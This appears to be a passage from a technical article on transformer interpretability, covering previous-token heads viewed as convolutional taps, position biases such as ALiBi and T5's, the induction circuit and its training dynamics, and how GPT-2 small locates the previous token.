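Two heads can compute the difference $x_t - x_{t-1}$ if one attends to the current token with the value-output matrix $I$ and the other attends to the previous token with $-I$. A single previous-token head with the matrix $-I$ is also enough, because its output is added to the residual stream, which already contains $x_t$. In GPT-2 small, each head can do this in only 64 directions because its value-output matrix has rank at most 64. A transformer can therefore implement negative taps, but they come from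 the value-output matrices of heads with different attention patterns.

Experiments suggest that these restrictions cost little in a full layer. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* introduces a convolution with nearly the same restrictions as a fixed-offset head. Its coordinates fall into groups, and all coordinates in a group share one kernel. A softmax makes the weights of each kernel positive and makes them sum to 1:

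$$a_d = \frac{e^{b_d}}{\sum_{n} e^{b_n}}$$

Here $b_d$ is a learned number for offset $d$, and the sum runs over the offsets in the window. With matrices before and after this step, the layer is equivalent to a set of attention heads whose weights depend only on offset. For 1,024 coordinates and a width of 7, an ordinary convolution has about 7.3 million weights, and a lightweight convolution with 16 groups has 112 weights, not counting those matrices.

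The paper compares the designs on English–German translation. Replacing self-attention with ordinary convolutions of width 3 lowered the score from 26.9 to 25.9 BLEU. Convolutions with a separate kernel for each coordinate and wider windows in higher layers scored 26.5 with some extra regularization. Sharing kernels within groups left the score at 26.5, and adding the softmax raised it to 26.6. Negative weights didn't help in a related experiment on dynamic convolutions, whose kernels vary from token to token. A normalization that allows negative weights scored 26.8, compared with 26.9 for the softmax. A layer with only positive kernel weights can still compute differences, because the matrices around the kernels can supply negative signs when combining the 16 groups.

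*Translution*, by Fan and colleagues, offers some evidence that restricting attention to one matrix for all offsets hurts language models. It removes the restriction by giving attention separate query, key and value matrices for each offset. In a six-layer language model that reads 160 tokens at a time, this lowered perplexity from 60.40 to 56.26. It also increased the parameters from 22.0 million to 127.5 million, which might explain the gain, but a compressed version with only 23.7 million parameters reached 57.97, more than half the improvement. In a larger model, the compressed version lowered perplexity by only 0.63, to 39.25, so the benefit may shrink with size. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the value matrices, because the separate query and key matrices affect where the model attends.

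### The start of the text

A head's attention weights sum to 1 at every position. This rarely matters, because the value-output matrix can scale the result up or down. At the first token, however, there is no previous token, and the causal mask allows attention only to the first token itself, so a previous-token head puts all its weight there.

A convolution usually pads the edge, treating missing inputs as zeros, whereas a previous-token head at the first token attends to that same token. This difference can cause errors. Suppose a detector for "very very" adds the "very" coordinates of the current and previous tokens and responds if the sum exceeds 1. If a text begins with a single "very", the head causes the word to be counted twice, and the detector responds by mistake. With padding, the sum is 1 and the detector stays at zero.

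Cordonnier and colleagues avoid this problem by padding the input to the attention layer with zeros as well. For text, this means placing zero vectors before the first token, so that a head can attend to them and add nothing. A special token at the start of every text could serve the same purpose if the head's value-output matrix maps it to roughly zero.

### Distance biases as kernels

The heads in the construction ignore content because the content part of their logits is set to zero. In a trained model, that part is usually nonzero, so the attention weights at a given offset can change from one text to the next. For this reason, *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) describes self-attention as a way to generate convolutional filters that vary from place to place.

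The effect of content on attention depends on how large the content part of the logit is relative to the positional part. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 5$, the previous token received 98.7% of the attention. If the token two back matches the query so well that its logit rises by 5, the two tokens get about half each. The same rise would hardly change the attention of a head with $\alpha = 20$.

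The easiest models in which to separate the two parts are those that add a number to each logit based on distance:

$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{c}} + b_{i-j}$$

Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the added number acts as a multiplier, and the attention weight is proportional to

$$e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{c}} \; \times \; e^{b_{i-j}}$$

The second factor depends only on offset, so it is the same at every position. If all tokens had the same content, the first factor would be constant and the second alone would determine the attention pattern. This pattern is the head's positional kernel. In real text, the first factor reweights the kernel, giving more weight to tokens that match the query and less to others.

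T5, a language model from 2020, learns these numbers. It has one for distance 0, another for distance 1 and so on, up to a point beyond which several distances share a number (Press, Smith and Lewis, *Train Short, Test Long*, 2021). Such a model can form a previous-token head by learning a large number for distance 1.

Press and colleagues propose a simpler scheme without learned biases, ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases). The bias at distance $d$ is $-md$, where each head has its own fixed slope $m$. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The positional kernel shrinks by the same factor with every step back. For the steepest slope, it gives about 39% of the weight to the current token, 24% to the previous one and 14% to the one before that. For the shallowest, the weight halves only about every 177 tokens.

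An ALiBi kernel therefore always peaks at the current token, and the previous token gets at most 25% of the weight, whatever the slope. A head could use its queries and keys to suppress the current token, but with the steepest of the eight slopes and otherwise equal content, the previous token would get only 39%. Any further increase would also have to come from the queries and keys. ALiBi makes heads favor recent tokens but can't, on its own, make them select a particular offset.

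Biases of this kind help a model keep a relative rule at positions it never saw in training. Press and colleagues trained language models on passages of 512 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With absolute position vectors made of sine and cosine waves, extra context helped only up to about 20 additional tokens, and performance fell after about 50. With T5's biases, it helped up to about 600. ALiBi models still performed well on sequences of 10,000 tokens. The results are for whole models rather than individual heads, but they are what one would expect if the heads' positional kernels stayed the same further into the text.

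### Lightweight convolutions inside BERT

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutions and Self-Attention*, argue that researchers had been adding convolutions to attention without describing them that way. They equate T5's position biases with the weights of a lightweight convolution before the softmax. The two are exactly equivalent for a head with a limited window and no content term. In other heads, the bias multiplies the content-based weights, so the result isn't the sum of an attention layer and a convolution.

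They make the same connection for dynamic convolutions, whose kernel the model computes from the current token. In *Pay Less Attention*, each offset has a learned vector, and its dot product with the current token's vector gives the weight at that offset before the softmax. The model can therefore look one token back after some words and three back after others, but the content of the tokens it reads has no influence on the weights. Chang and colleagues show that an earlier way of encoding relative position in attention, which Shaw and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds exactly such a term to the logits. Putting all three parts together gives

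$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{q_i \cdot w_{i-j}}{\sqrt{c}} + b_{i-j}$$

where $w_d$ is a learned vector for offset $d$. The last term is a fixed kernel. The middle term is a dynamic one, and a head that relies on it satisfies the requirement of relative position but still fails the requirement of ignoring content.

Chang and colleagues compared these options by training versions of BERT in two sizes, with about 13 million and 109 million parameters. The kernels covered eight positions in each direction. The table gives scores on GLUE, a set of sentence-classification tasks, and separately on the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Only the version in the second row adds absolute position vectors to the input.

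| Position information | GLUE, small model | Grammaticality, small model | GLUE, large model | Grammaticality, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 13.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Absolute position vectors | 71.1 | 30.8 | 78.5 | 50.3 |
| Fixed kernel | 74.5 | 42.1 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| Dynamic kernel | 74.7 | 39.1 | 78.6 | 50.9 |
| Fixed and dynamic kernel | 75.2 | 40.4 | 78.7 | 50.4 |

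In the small model, a fixed kernel clearly outperformed absolute position vectors, especially on grammaticality, which depends heavily on neighbouring words. Chang and colleagues take the further gain from dynamic kernels as a sign that different tokens benefit from attending to different offsets. The evidence for this is weak, because that gain is only 0.2 points on GLUE and the fixed kernel did better on grammaticality. The differences nearly disappeared in the large model, which trained for eight times as many steps and may have learned from absolute vectors what the small model got from the kernel. Similarly, the fixed patterns of Raganato and colleagues helped most when data was scarce.

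Some of the learned kernels peaked at the previous or next token, much like the positional heads that Voita and colleagues had found. Others fell off gradually in one direction. A few were nearly flat or even reduced the weight of neighbouring tokens, and these heads probably relied on content to find more distant words. The training objective didn't require any head to prefer a neighbour, so the peaks are fairly good evidence that such heads are useful to a model that also has content-based attention.

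Chang and colleagues also tried a less restricted convolution, with a separate weight for each coordinate and offset. They added it after the softmax, so its weights could be negative and didn't have to sum to 1. The small model scored 73.5 on GLUE with this addition, compared with 74.5 with a fixed kernel inside the softmax. As in the translation experiments, making the convolution less restricted than an attention pattern brought no benefit.

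*Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* reports the strongest early language-modelling result for kernels without content matching. A model with dynamic convolutions in place of self-attention reached a perplexity of 26.67 on a corpus of news text, compared with 26.73 for self-attention. The paper presents its results as a challenge to the importance of content-based attention, which is fair for single sentences. But the corpus consists of shuffled sentences, which the models read one at a time, so the experiment couldn't detect what content-based heads contribute in long texts, such as finding a name or a phrase several paragraphs back.

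### Models without a separate position term

All of these constructions rely on a part of the logit that contains position and nothing else. GPT-2 has no such part, because it adds an absolute position vector $p_i$ to the token's vector before the first layer. If $x_i$ now stands for the content alone, the logit in that layer is

$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\, (x_i + p_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, (x_j + p_j)$$

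if we again leave aside layer normalization. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One involves only content, two mix content with position, and only the term $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j$ involves position alone. The same two matrices appear in all four, so setting them to zero for content would also remove the positional term.

Li and colleagues (2021) point out that the construction therefore doesn't apply to models with only absolute position vectors. Such a model could still have a good previous-token head, provided that position and content occupy different directions in the residual stream. The matrices could then respond mainly to position and largely ignore content. The positional term would also have to depend almost entirely on the difference between $i$ and $j$. The head in GPT-2 small whose attention pattern barely changed between sentences must come close to this, at least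 for the first ten tokens of a sentence.

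## 2021–2024: the previous-token head in the induction circuit

The best-understood use of a previous-token head is in the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. They found it in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. After "A B" has appeared in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "B" the next time "A" appears. To do so, an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

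### How the circuit continues a repeated phrase

Given the text "green tea or green", preceded by the special token these models place at the start of every text, the circuit should predict "tea".

At each position, the previous-token head writes a record of the preceding token, so at "tea" it writes a record of "green". In the next layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token and compares it with the records at all positions.

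| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Match with the current "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (start) | no |
| 1 | green | (start) | no |
| 2 | tea | green | yes |
| 3 | or | tea | no |
| 4 | green (current) | or | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2, and its value-output matrix copies the token there, which makes "tea" more likely. When no record matches, the head attends to the start token and does almost nothing. Without a start token, the previous-token head at the first "green" could attend only to "green" itself, which would create a false match.

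To write this down, let $e_j$ be the vector of the token at position $j$ and $W$ the value-output matrix of an ideal previous-token head. After the first layer, the residual stream contains

$$r_j = e_j + W e_{j-1}$$

The induction head computes queries from $r_i$ and keys from $r_j$, so its attention logit is a sum of four terms. The circuit relies on the term

$$e_i^\top \left( W_Q^\top W_K W \right) e_{j-1}$$

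where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head (leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{c}$). This term compares the current token with the token before the source position. The matrix in brackets has to give a high value when the two tokens are the same and a low one when they differ, and the other three terms have to be small.

The previous-token head has to write its copy in directions of the residual stream separate from those that hold the current token. If the matrix $W$ were the identity, the vector at "tea" would be the sum of "tea" and "green", with nothing to indicate which came first, and the induction head would attend to both occurrences of "green" as much as to "tea". In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reports that researchers at Redwood Research found this separation when they replicated the circuit. In Redwood's models, the previous-token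 head copies token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's query and key matrices translate it back.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the previous repetition. The researchers also examined the weights of the induction heads. In all of them, the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as a matrix that maps each token to itself does.

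The previous-token head in their model also gave some attention to the current token and to the token two back. According to a later correction, which fixed a software error in one diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and on its position. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model, if it has no MLPs, amounts to statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens plus a large collection of what they call skip-trigrams. These are rules of the form "A … B C", which make C more likely if B is the current token and A occurred earlier.

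Skip-trigrams are useful but inflexible. If one head makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the head's attention to "keep" doesn't depend on which token comes next, and the effect of "keep" on the prediction is the same after "in" as after "at".

Induction doesn't fit into a table of such rules, because A and B can be any tokens. It predicts B after the text "A B C A" and C after "A C B A". A one-layer model whose attention depends only on content has to make the same prediction for both, because the current token and the set of earlier tokens are the same. A head with a fixed offset of 2 would copy the right token in both texts, but it would fail on "A B C D A", where B is three positions back. The induction circuit solves the problem with a key at B that contains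 information about A, and in a standard transformer only an earlier layer can put that information there.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) tests this limitation on artificial sequences in which some pairs of adjacent tokens stay the same across sequences and others change. One-layer transformers failed to predict the changing pairs reliably, but two-layer transformers succeeded by developing the induction circuit.

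### Shifting and detecting in separate steps

A previous-token head does only part of what a kernel in InceptionV1 does. The kernel shifts its inputs, weights them and adds them up in one step, and a threshold follows immediately. The head only moves information by one position, and a later component, the induction head, does the detection. The induction head compares one part of the text with another, and its weights determine only which tokens count as the same, whereas a curve detector compares the image with a pattern stored in its weights.

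The previous-token head can still reasonably be called a one-tap filter, because a single tap of a curve-detecting kernel doesn't detect anything by itself either. Detection requires the sum over all taps. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues treat such a head as one term of a convolution, in line with the construction by Cordonnier and colleagues. An MLP neuron that takes the sum as input resembles a unit in a vision network, except that its weights are indexed by attention head rather than by relative position.

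Elhage and colleagues extend the comparison to heads without a fixed offset, such as one that attends to the previous verb, which they regard as similar to a convolution. This stretches the term too far to be of much help. Researchers could interpret the curve kernels because the 25 weights formed a grid with a known geometry, but "previous verb" and "start of the clause" have no comparable arrangement.

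Within the induction circuit, however, "shift" describes the previous-token head better than "filter". A tap in a curve kernel gives large weights to some features and small ones to others. In the simple account of the circuit, the previous-token head instead passes on the identity of every token, and the induction head's matrices largely reverse the change of directions that $W$ made, leaving only the move by one position. The circuit also produces no feature for "green tea" as a unit. The vector at "tea" combines two neighbouring tokens, but the induction head uses the record of "green" to locate "tea", not as part of a larger pattern.

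The circuit looks more like a convolution if the induction head matches several tokens at once. Suppose the keys contain the two preceding tokens and the query contains the current token and the one before it. The match can then take the form

$$e_i^\top M_0\, e_{j-1} + e_{i-1}^\top M_1\, e_{j-2}$$

which is highest where the last two tokens occurred earlier in the same order. For a given current position, this is a two-tap kernel that slides over the earlier text, with taps $e_i^\top M_0$ and $e_{i-1}^\top M_1$. But its taps change with every new token, because they come from the text itself. A convolution has the same taps for every text.

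Two previous-token heads in different layers can together carry information over two positions, much as stacked kernels widen the window of a convolutional network. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads with an offset of 2, and they suggest that such chains may make offset-2 heads unnecessary. This remains speculative, because chains of heads that pass information along in this way contributed little to the predictions of their two-layer model.

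### Building the shift into the keys

If an induction head needs only a shifted key, a model with shifted keys built in should be able to do without the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues tested this idea with an architecture that they call "smeared keys". For each head, they introduced a trainable number $\alpha$ and replaced every key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

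The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key.

This is a causal convolution of width 2. Its taps, $\sigma(\alpha) W_K$ and $(1 - \sigma(\alpha)) W_K$, are positive multiples of the same matrix, with coefficients that sum to 1. A single attention head that splits its attention between the current and previous tokens in a fixed ratio has the same restrictions.

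With smeared keys, the match between query and key also becomes a mixture:

$$q_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, q_i \cdot k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$$

Only the second part is useful for induction. If the two parts had equal weight, a query from "green" would match both occurrences of "green" as well as "tea". If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the query matches almost only "tea". One learned number is enough to turn a head that finds earlier copies of a token into one that finds the tokens that followed those copies.

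Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In ordinary models with more than one layer, this difference rises abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units of loss). At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average. Induction heads form in the same window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the overall loss curve shows a visible bump. The researchers call this transition the phase change, and it does not occur in ordinary one-layer models.

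One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues tested smeared keys only in these small models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about larger ones.

The result for one-layer models suggests that a very simple operation can replace the previous-token head in the circuit. The learned mixture is the same at every position and on every text, and it uses no value-output matrix. A head that attended only by relative position, regardless of content, would therefore be sufficient for induction, although this doesn't show that the heads in ordinary models do so. The earlier phase change suggests that models normally spend some of their training time forming a previous-token head and connecting it to an induction head.

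Smeared keys replace only part of what a previous-token head could do, because they affect only where a head attends. A previous-token head writes into the residual stream, so later queries, values and MLPs can also use its output.

### How training finds the previous-token head

In an ordinary model, training has to form both heads of the circuit. The previous-token head's records of preceding tokens may be useless until an induction head reads them, and the induction head has nothing to match without those records.

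Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this problem in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Their task uses images of handwritten characters rather than text. The model receives two images, each followed by its label, then one of the two images again, and has to give the matching label. Labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The model's accuracy stays at 50% for a long time because it guesses between the two labels in the sequence, then climbs to 99.99% as induction heads form.

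The researchers explain such plateaus with a toy model in which three learned quantities multiply together. In the simplest version, with single numbers and a target of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - abc)^2$$

and gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $bc\,(1 - abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Setting $c$ to its final value of 1 raises the rate to about 0.1, and setting both $b$ and $c$ to 1 raises it to 0.9. Each quantity improves slowly until the others are in place, so the loss stays nearly flat and then falls quickly.

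Singh and colleagues looked for the corresponding parts of the induction circuit by supplying some of its computations in finished form from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. They used a model with a single induction head in the second layer for these runs.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Effect on the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
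| Attention pattern of the previous-token head | What that head copies, matching, copying the label | Similar to the curve with nothing supplied |
| Complete first-layer output | Matching, copying the label | Much sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer output and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
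| First-layer output and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline |

Supplying a perfect previous-token pattern made little difference, which suggests that learning where to attend is not the bottleneck in learning the circuit. Supplying the whole first-layer output helped much more. But in that run the researchers also kept the copied information separate from the current token's own, which may explain part of the benefit. The smeared-key result fits this reading because a smeared key provides both the shift and a usable copy. The copy is usable because the preceding key has already passed through the same matrix that the head uses for matching.

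The clamping runs also show that the delay depends on a third component, copying the label, as well as on the previous-token head and the matching step. Adding labels postpones the phase change by making copying harder. Adding image classes also postpones it, because matching becomes harder.

In this model, training reliably produces previous-token copying only at the positions where it helps with the task. The model has to copy information about each image to the label after it, but it doesn't have to copy information about labels to the images after them, because every sequence has the same length and layout. Singh and colleagues report that this label-to-image copying doesn't robustly emerge. The previous-token heads are therefore not strictly convolutional, since a convolution applies its kernel at every position, whether or not the result is useful there.

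The full model also had three previous-token heads. Any one of them was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Removing a single previous-token head from a trained model may therefore have little effect even if the circuit depends on such heads.

It is uncertain how well these results transfer to language. A record of the preceding item has no value by itself in the image task, but in ordinary text a record of the preceding token can improve predictions even without an induction head. For example, "City" is more likely after "York" if the token before "York" was "New". A previous-token head could begin to form for that reason alone. Some heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models support this possibility, because they strongly preferred certain relative positions even though the models couldn't form an induction circuit.

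*Birth of a Transformer* describes the order of learning in more detail. In its artificial sequences, the models learn the unchanging token pairs first. The induction circuit then develops "in a top-down fashion", from the later layer to the earlier one, which would make the previous-token head the last part to form. This order is possible because copying tokens from the context can help a little before the model can select the right one. The plateau in the image task, where the model guesses between the two labels it has seen, is consistent with this order.

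The same work treats weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors as sums of outer products. With absolute position vectors $p_t$, a previous-token head could store the pairs of adjacent positions:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

If the position vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the logit $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j$ is close to 1 for $j = i-1$ and close to 0 for all other positions. Such a head would ignore content, but it would need a separate entry for each position, whereas a convolution shares one weight across positions. It would have no entries for positions beyond the length of the training texts. A head can therefore attend to the previous token at every position within its training range without containing a general rule about relative position.

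### How much of the loss the simple account explains

In the simple account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values directly from the tokens. Researchers have tested how much of the head's benefit remains when all other contributions are removed.

The Redwood researchers replaced learned attention weights in their two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

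Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test. Researchers hypothesize which inputs to a component matter, then replace all the others with the corresponding inputs from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. They applied the method to another two-layer attention-only model, which has eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the loss only where the current token was one that makes induction particularly helpful. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of the increase disappeared when the heads received only the inputs that the simple account allows.

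| Restricted part of the induction heads | Permitted input from the real text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Token at the source position | 90% |
| Keys | Preceding token, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries | Current token | 51% |
| All three | All of the above | 35% |

The simple account is therefore incomplete, but the largest loss behind the 35% figure came from the queries, not the previous-token head. Other first-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads appear to rely on the changed version. When the researchers let all first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns from an unrelated text, the recovered share rose to 62%. Letting the last three tokens influence queries and keys raised it to 76%, which is further evidence that induction heads match more than one token.

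Three of the first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these heads as if they always attended to the current token itself brought the total to 86%. This makes sense because all copies of a token have the same content in the first layer. A head's attention pattern can therefore depend heavily on the text while its output stays almost the same.

The previous-token head also depended on content. On "to" and on full stops, it gave unusual weight to the current token. After "a" or "an", it tended to attend to the token two back. The tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and in "I’ve" the head at "ve" attended past both of them to "I". These exceptions may be useful, since half an apostrophe is little help in predicting what comes next. A convolutional tap can't reproduce them. When the researchers used a short list of such cases to separate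 typical from atypical positions, the recovered share rose from 86% to 89%.

This is consistent with the 99% that the Redwood researchers recovered with exact previous-token attention. Scrubbing replaces the head's attention pattern with one from another text, and that pattern may contain an exception exactly where the induction head relies on the preceding token. Misplaced exceptions therefore worsen the result. Exact previous-token attention has no exceptions, and removing them lost only about 1% in the models where researchers tried it. In small models, then, the head visibly departs from a fixed offset on certain tokens, but these departures seem to contribute little to prediction.

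### Larger models

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues followed models with up to 13 billion parameters through training and found the same phase change and the same sudden appearance of induction heads. But they removed heads only from small models, and they describe the evidence for large ones as mostly correlational. Their main experiments on removing heads also can't measure what a previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit. A head removed in these experiments stops affecting the outputs of later heads but still influences their attention patterns, and a previous-token head contributes to the circuit only through that influence.

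Some induction heads in the largest model do more than copy. One head attends to the word in an earlier English, French or German sentence that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Another, tested on lines of text that follow a few templates, gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the right template. Both heads also repeat random tokens, so they meet the usual definition of an induction head. To translate, the same circuit would need information about the preceding word's meaning as well as its identity. A previous-token head could supply both, since it copies from the residual stream, where earlier layers may have added information about meaning. This explanation is a hypothesis, because Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace the mechanism in models of this size.

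*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the two-head circuit as the standard explanation of induction. The head-removal experiments it cites in support were also done on attention-only models.

An induction head in a larger model doesn't necessarily depend on a previous-token head. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum identified likely induction heads in publicly available models, including the largest version of GPT-2, from their attention and their effect on predictions. This method shows what a head does but not how its keys and queries arise. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and brings back its position vector, and the induction head rotates this vector forward by one position to find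 the token that followed that copy.

In "green tea or green", the earlier head would retrieve position 1 from the first "green", and the induction head would turn it into position 2 and attend to "tea". The induction head's query and key matrices perform the shift by one, so no head has to attend to the previous token. This mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2's added position vectors supply. The models in which researchers first traced the circuit add position only to queries and keys, so they can't use this mechanism. Models with rotary position encoding also lack those vectors.

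## 2023–2025: how GPT-2 locates the previous token

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's vector, with a different one for each of its 1,024 positions. A head at position 500 could therefore find the previous token with a query that matches the vector for position 499. Experiments since 2023 suggest that the main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small use a less direct method that relies on the causal mask and the output of earlier heads.

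### The helix of position vectors

In GPT-2 small, each position vector has 768 coordinates, but three directions account for about 90% of the variation among the vectors. The vectors form a helix along these directions, which Adam Yedidia described in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023). The helix is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted, which include retrained versions from Stanford, but only rough in the largest, GPT-2 XL.

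In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, Farrell reports the same shape in a much smaller model and suggests that it lets one pair of query and key matrices find a relative position anywhere in the text. Sine and cosine waves have the same advantage.

The first and last positions don't fit the pattern. In Farrell's model, the vector for position 1023 lies near the centre of the plot, away from the curve. This is the last position, so no later token can attend to it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect that GPT-2 was never trained to predict the token after it. If so, training would not have pushed this vector toward any particular place.

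The position vectors of GPT-2 small also interfere little with token content. They lie mostly in about 30 directions, which are roughly the directions in which the token vectors vary least. GPT-2 therefore largely meets the condition for heads to respond to position and ignore content, at least in the first layer.

### Small models that match positions directly

In *Sparse attention 4* (2026), Liu trained a tiny one-layer model to read four tokens and output the third. The model failed without position vectors but mostly succeeded with them, because training moved the vector for the third position to the opposite side from the other three. The trained query and key matrices gave higher scores to pairs of vectors on opposite sides, so the query at the fourth position selected the third. But the model only had to attend to the previous token from one position, and the task became harder as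 the context grew.

Farrell's two-layer model has a previous-token head, L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, both counted from zero), that works at many positions. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell ran the model on random tokens, once with only the position vectors, once with only the token vectors, and once with both. With position vectors alone, L0H3 gave practically all its attention to the previous token. With both, it split most of its attention between the previous token and the special token at the start of the text. The current token and the token two positions back got about 7% each.

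Testing on random tokens rules out the possibility that the head follows grammar. However, the published curves are averages over many sequences, so they don't show how much the attention weights vary from one text to another.

Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two positions back. With position vectors alone, it gives about 59% of its attention to that token, 28% to the previous one and 10% to the one three back. Adding token content spreads the attention out into roughly a weighted average of the last five tokens. Elhage and colleagues had seen no such heads in their models, although this one is much less sharp than Farrell's previous-token head.

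The model also fails to complete a repeated pair of tokens if the pair first appeared at the very start of the text. If "A B" occurs at positions 1 and 2 and "A" comes up again, the model gives "B" an average probability of 0.055. If "A B" occurs at positions 0 and 1, the probability is 0.0000072. With position vectors alone, L0H3 can't look back from position 1 to position 0. This may be the cause, but Farrell points out that the problem could also be in what the head copies or in the induction head. The model probably always had a special start token at position 0 in training, so it never had to handle this case.

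### GPT-2 with blurred positions

A follow-up study in August 2023 tested whether GPT-2 small also matches positions directly. It averaged the position vectors within each group of ten neighbouring positions, making all ten identical. A head that relied on these vectors alone could no longer identify which token in the group came last.

The averaging barely changed the model's output. One prompt contains a dozen requests to repeat a string exactly, and the last string is "apple orange". GPT-2 small predicts "apple" or a variant of it with more than 99% probability, and "orange" if the words are reversed. Both results held after the averaging. Performance began to degrade only with groups of about 50 to 100.

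The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also looked almost the same as before. Later plots of all 144 heads showed little change in most, but L0H4 and L0H7 were important exceptions. First-layer heads have only these vectors and the mask as sources of position information, so it makes sense that some depend on the original vectors.

Another experiment left the position vectors intact but prevented every fifth position from attending to the previous one in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11, a head in layer 4, so that head must depend on information that earlier heads carry from each token to the next.

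The information that distinguishes positions within a group of ten probably comes from the causal mask. If a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, the start token gets 10% of that attention when ten tokens are visible and 1% when a hundred are. The head's output therefore indicates roughly how far into the text the current token is. Neighbouring positions also average over nearly the same tokens, so their outputs are similar.

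It is less clear how these signals could separate neighbouring tokens far into a text, where the start token's share changes by only about one millionth between 900 and 901 visible tokens. The experiments show that GPT-2 has position information besides the original vectors, but they don't fully explain how that information becomes precise enough to locate the previous token.

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) provides independent evidence for a coarse signal of this kind. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small continues "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". One of the heads responsible, L8H11, attends to the first letter of the word whose initial comes next. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third words' initials hardly affected this head. But when the model was predicting the first letter, swapping how much attention earlier heads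 gave the start token from those two positions shifted L8H11's attention from the first word's initial towards the third's. Swaps between words closer together had little effect, so this signal may be too coarse to identify a neighbour.

Their acronym circuit also includes L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11, which they independently identified as previous-token heads or "fuzzy versions" of them. These heads help carry information from one word's initial to the next word's initial, which is always two tokens later in the test prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether a fuzzy head attends beyond the previous token or two heads pass the information along in turn.

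### The position signal in later layers

To find out what position information reaches later layers, the 2023 study ran GPT-2 small on texts that repeat one token 1,024 times. Because the token is always the same, any differences in the residual stream between positions must come from position. Before the first layer, these are the differences between the original position vectors. By layer 2, they form a new helix that follows a different path through almost the same three dimensions. Changing the repeated token barely affects the result.

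The study calls these later vectors extended positional embeddings. Averaging them in groups of ten just before L2H2 severely disrupts that head, but averaging the original vectors does not. L2H2 therefore uses position information that the first two layers have reworked and made more precise.

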